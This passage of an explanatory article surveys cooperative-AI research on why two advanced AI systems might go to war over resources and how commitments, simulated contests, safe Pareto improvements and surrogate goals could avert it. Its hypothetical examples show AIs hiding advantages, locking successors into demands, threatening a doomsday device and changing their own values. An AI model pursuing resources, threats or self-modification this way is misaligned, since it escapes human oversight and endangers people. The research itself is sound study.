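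DiGiovanni and Clifton use a shared random signal that occasionally makes both programs disclose and cooperate without checking, so that they don't simulate each other forever. This creates a small chance that a cheat will exploit a program that skipped the check.

The paper suggests protecting B's secrets while A reads its program by placing copies of both systems in a sealed box. The copies can inspect each other's full code, but they can send out only their decisions and any evidence the programs agree to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The paper acknowledges that current AI systems can't make their commitments this transparent. Systems from different developers might be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it.

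Indivisibility makes little difference to this problem. If the stock were divisible, A would offer B 0.09 of it instead of a 0.09 chance of getting all of it, and a strong B would have the same reason to refuse an inspection.

### Simulated and limited wars

In an online forum debate about cooperation between AI systems, one participant suggested that two AIs could replace a war with a less destructive contest, such as a simulated war or a real one in 1% of the universe, and bind themselves to accept the result. They wouldn't have to agree on the odds. If A and B each expect to win a simulated war with probability 0.7, each values it at 0.7, compared with 0.63 for a real one. Both are therefore willing to take part, though at least one of them must be wrong about its chances.

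The two sides do have to agree that the contest is a good substitute. Another participant replied that two agents who know too little about each other to strike a bargain may also know too little to agree on how to exchange information. The debate then turned to an AI with a secret advantage that it would lose by revealing. Its rival could promise it a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the advantage. But learning that the advantage exists might help the rival prepare for it, and the advantage might be a way to cheat on such promises. A further objection was that both sides would have to share everything they knew, including their code, with a neutral system that controlled all the relevant resources, so they would need something close to a merger before they could start bargaining.

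A limited war needs no simulator, but it may predict the outcome of a full war poorly. If A has a weapon that works only by surprise, A must either reveal it in the limited war or save it. If A saves it and loses, A may still expect to win a full war.

Indivisibility makes this harder. If the stock is divisible and A and B both trust the simulation, they can settle the dispute by running it 1,000 times and giving A 60% of the stock if A wins 600 runs. If the stock is indivisible, they also have to bind the loser of the simulated war to the result.

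### Demands that add up to more than there is

A and B might know all the relevant facts and still fight. DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, published in June 2026, leaves out private information and has two phases. In the first, before bargaining starts, each system can bind itself to limits on how it will bargain, find out what the other has bound itself to, or prepare in other ways. This phase ends once each knows which program the other has committed to. In the second, those programs determine what each system demands and what it will do if there is no deal. If one is bound to demand 50% of a resource and the other 70%, there is no deal, and each does what its program specifies, which may be to fight.

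It can be reasonable for the systems to risk making incompatible demands. Suppose A can bind itself to demand either 0.56 or 0.62, and B can bind itself to demand either 0.38 or 0.44. These numbers can be shares of a divisible stock or chances in a draw for an indivisible stake. If the demands add up to less than 1, the systems divide the remainder equally. If both systems choose their higher demand, the total is 1.06 and the demands cannot both be met.

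| | B demands 0.38 | B demands 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.56 | A 0.59, B 0.41 | A 0.56, B 0.44 |
| A demands 0.62 | A 0.62, B 0.38 | War: A 0.54, B 0.36 |

Each system does better by making its higher demand if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to make its lower one. If both think so, both make the higher demand. Their demands then exceed the total by 0.06, so they fight, even though war destroys 0.10.

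DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how bad timing could cause this. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each learns too late that the other has done the same. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clash, but a system that others expect to back down invites high demands. A system might also avoid learning about its rival's commitments, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. This is risky because the rival might do the same.

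*Boomerang*, a proposal for avoiding some of these clashes, adds a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this choice depend on what the others decide. In the example, the delay would give A and B time to notice that 0.62 and 0.44 add up to too much. But a system that could bind itself outside the protocol could still commit early.

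For risk-neutral systems, the table is the same whether or not the stock is divisible, so indivisibility doesn't in itself make a clash more likely. But it has an indirect effect, because a draw, unlike a split, requires some way to bind the loser, and a system that can bind itself to accept defeat can probably also bind itself to a demand.

### Rival standards of fairness

A and B could use a shared standard of fairness to choose among the deals they both prefer to war, but they may hold different standards. A might think that a draw should match the odds of war, which gives it a 0.60 chance. B might think that they should split the savings from avoiding war equally, which gives A a 0.59 chance. If each refuses to accept less than its own standard gives it, they fight over 0.01 of the stock and destroy 0.10 of it.

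*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of two AIs that modify themselves to punish bullies, then find that they define bullying differently and end up locked into all-out war. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

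The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ very little. If A and B are risk-averse, with square-root utility, the Nash solution gives A about 0.601 of a divisible stock and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 0.598. Indivisibility removes this difference, because both solutions then give the same draw, in which A's chance of winning is about 0.595.

Experiments with simple learning agents suggest that such disagreements can prevent cooperation. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately and then had them play together. In one game, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. An impartial agent could defend any of three choices: the first option, which gives the higher total; the second, which is better for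 the worse-off player; or a coin toss between them, which maximises the product of the players' average payoffs.

Agents trained separately usually cooperated in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In games like this one, they did somewhat worse even when they followed the same standard, and much worse when they followed different standards. In a more complex game, some agents also mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished it.

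Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accepted several standards and switched when they noticed a partner following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when the two sides had no standard in common. But a flexible agent that meets a rigid one adopts the rigid one's standard, which gives developers a reason to build rigid agents. The agents were far simpler than current language models, but the same trade-off would apply to any negotiator whose rivals knew how flexible it was.

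An indivisible prize doesn't always lead to this kind of disagreement. If two systems are in identical positions, every impartial standard allows a fair coin toss. A's and B's positions differ because A is more likely to win a war.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A and B may not have to agree on what is fair if they can agree to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and sometimes leaves them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the example above, A and B could promise to make the same demands as before but, if those demands clash, to hold a draw instead of fighting, with each side's chance of winning the same as in a war. Only the bottom-right cell of the table changes, from 0.54 for A and 0.36 for B to 0.60 and 0.40.

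*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a similar lottery over territory as an example. If A and B disagreed about the odds, they could use a simulated war instead. DiGiovanni also gives an example in which the parties still fight. One AI demands half the say over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They agree that if their demands clash, each may try to take over, but neither will use the device.

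Another method works even when the parties can't agree on what would happen without a deal. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) discusses the game of Chicken, in which each player hopes to keep going while the other swerves. If both expect the other to swerve, neither sees a coin toss as an improvement. The players can instead commit to play a symbolic version of the game with better payoffs. In one example, a crash gives each player -2 instead of -9, and a player who swerves while the other keeps going gets 3 instead of 1. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have the same reasons for each choice and should play as they would have in the original game.

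The extra value comes partly from side payments. The second player can make a concession worth 8 to the first player, who then pays back 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common in randomly generated games.

An all-or-nothing goal can rule out these improvements, but an indivisible stake doesn't. If A and B each need 0.8 of the stock, the damage from war makes neither worse off, so avoiding that damage helps neither.

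### Why the parties might refuse an improvement

Once a draw replaces war, A and B have less reason to moderate their demands. In the table, each now does better with its higher demand whatever the other does. Suppose A would have demanded 0.56 and B 0.44 without the draw, so that B got 0.44. If the prospect of a draw leads A to demand 0.62 instead, the demands clash and B gets only a 0.40 chance, so B would have been better off refusing the draw.

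B might therefore agree only if A demands the same amount as it would have if B had refused, which DiGiovanni calls participation independence. A stricter condition is that A must demand the same amount as it would have if it had known in advance that B would refuse. For example, A could meet the first condition by demanding 60% whether or not B refuses, but fail the second because it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that B would refuse. Researchers haven't settled which condition agents would need to meet.

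A and B might also want different improvements. If A prefers a draw that gives it a 0.62 chance and B prefers one that gives A a 0.56 chance, they are again disagreeing about the odds. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that each list several fallback outcomes and choose one that appears on both lists. If the players believe that nobody will punish them for offering these fallbacks, each is willing to accept at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. This protects them when conflict would be worse than giving in, as with the doomsday device. It doesn't help A and B, because the worst efficient outcome for either of them is no better than war.

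Another approach, for handling threats, is to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose B might threaten to wreck A's hardware. A could make itself care just as much about keeping B from deleting a certain worthless file. B could then threaten the file instead, and if A refused to give in, the hardware would survive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann, who named it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an attempt to make language-model agents respond in the same way to threats against the surrogate goal and threats against the original one.

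DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that early mistakes could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial tests of whether current models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out these improvements.
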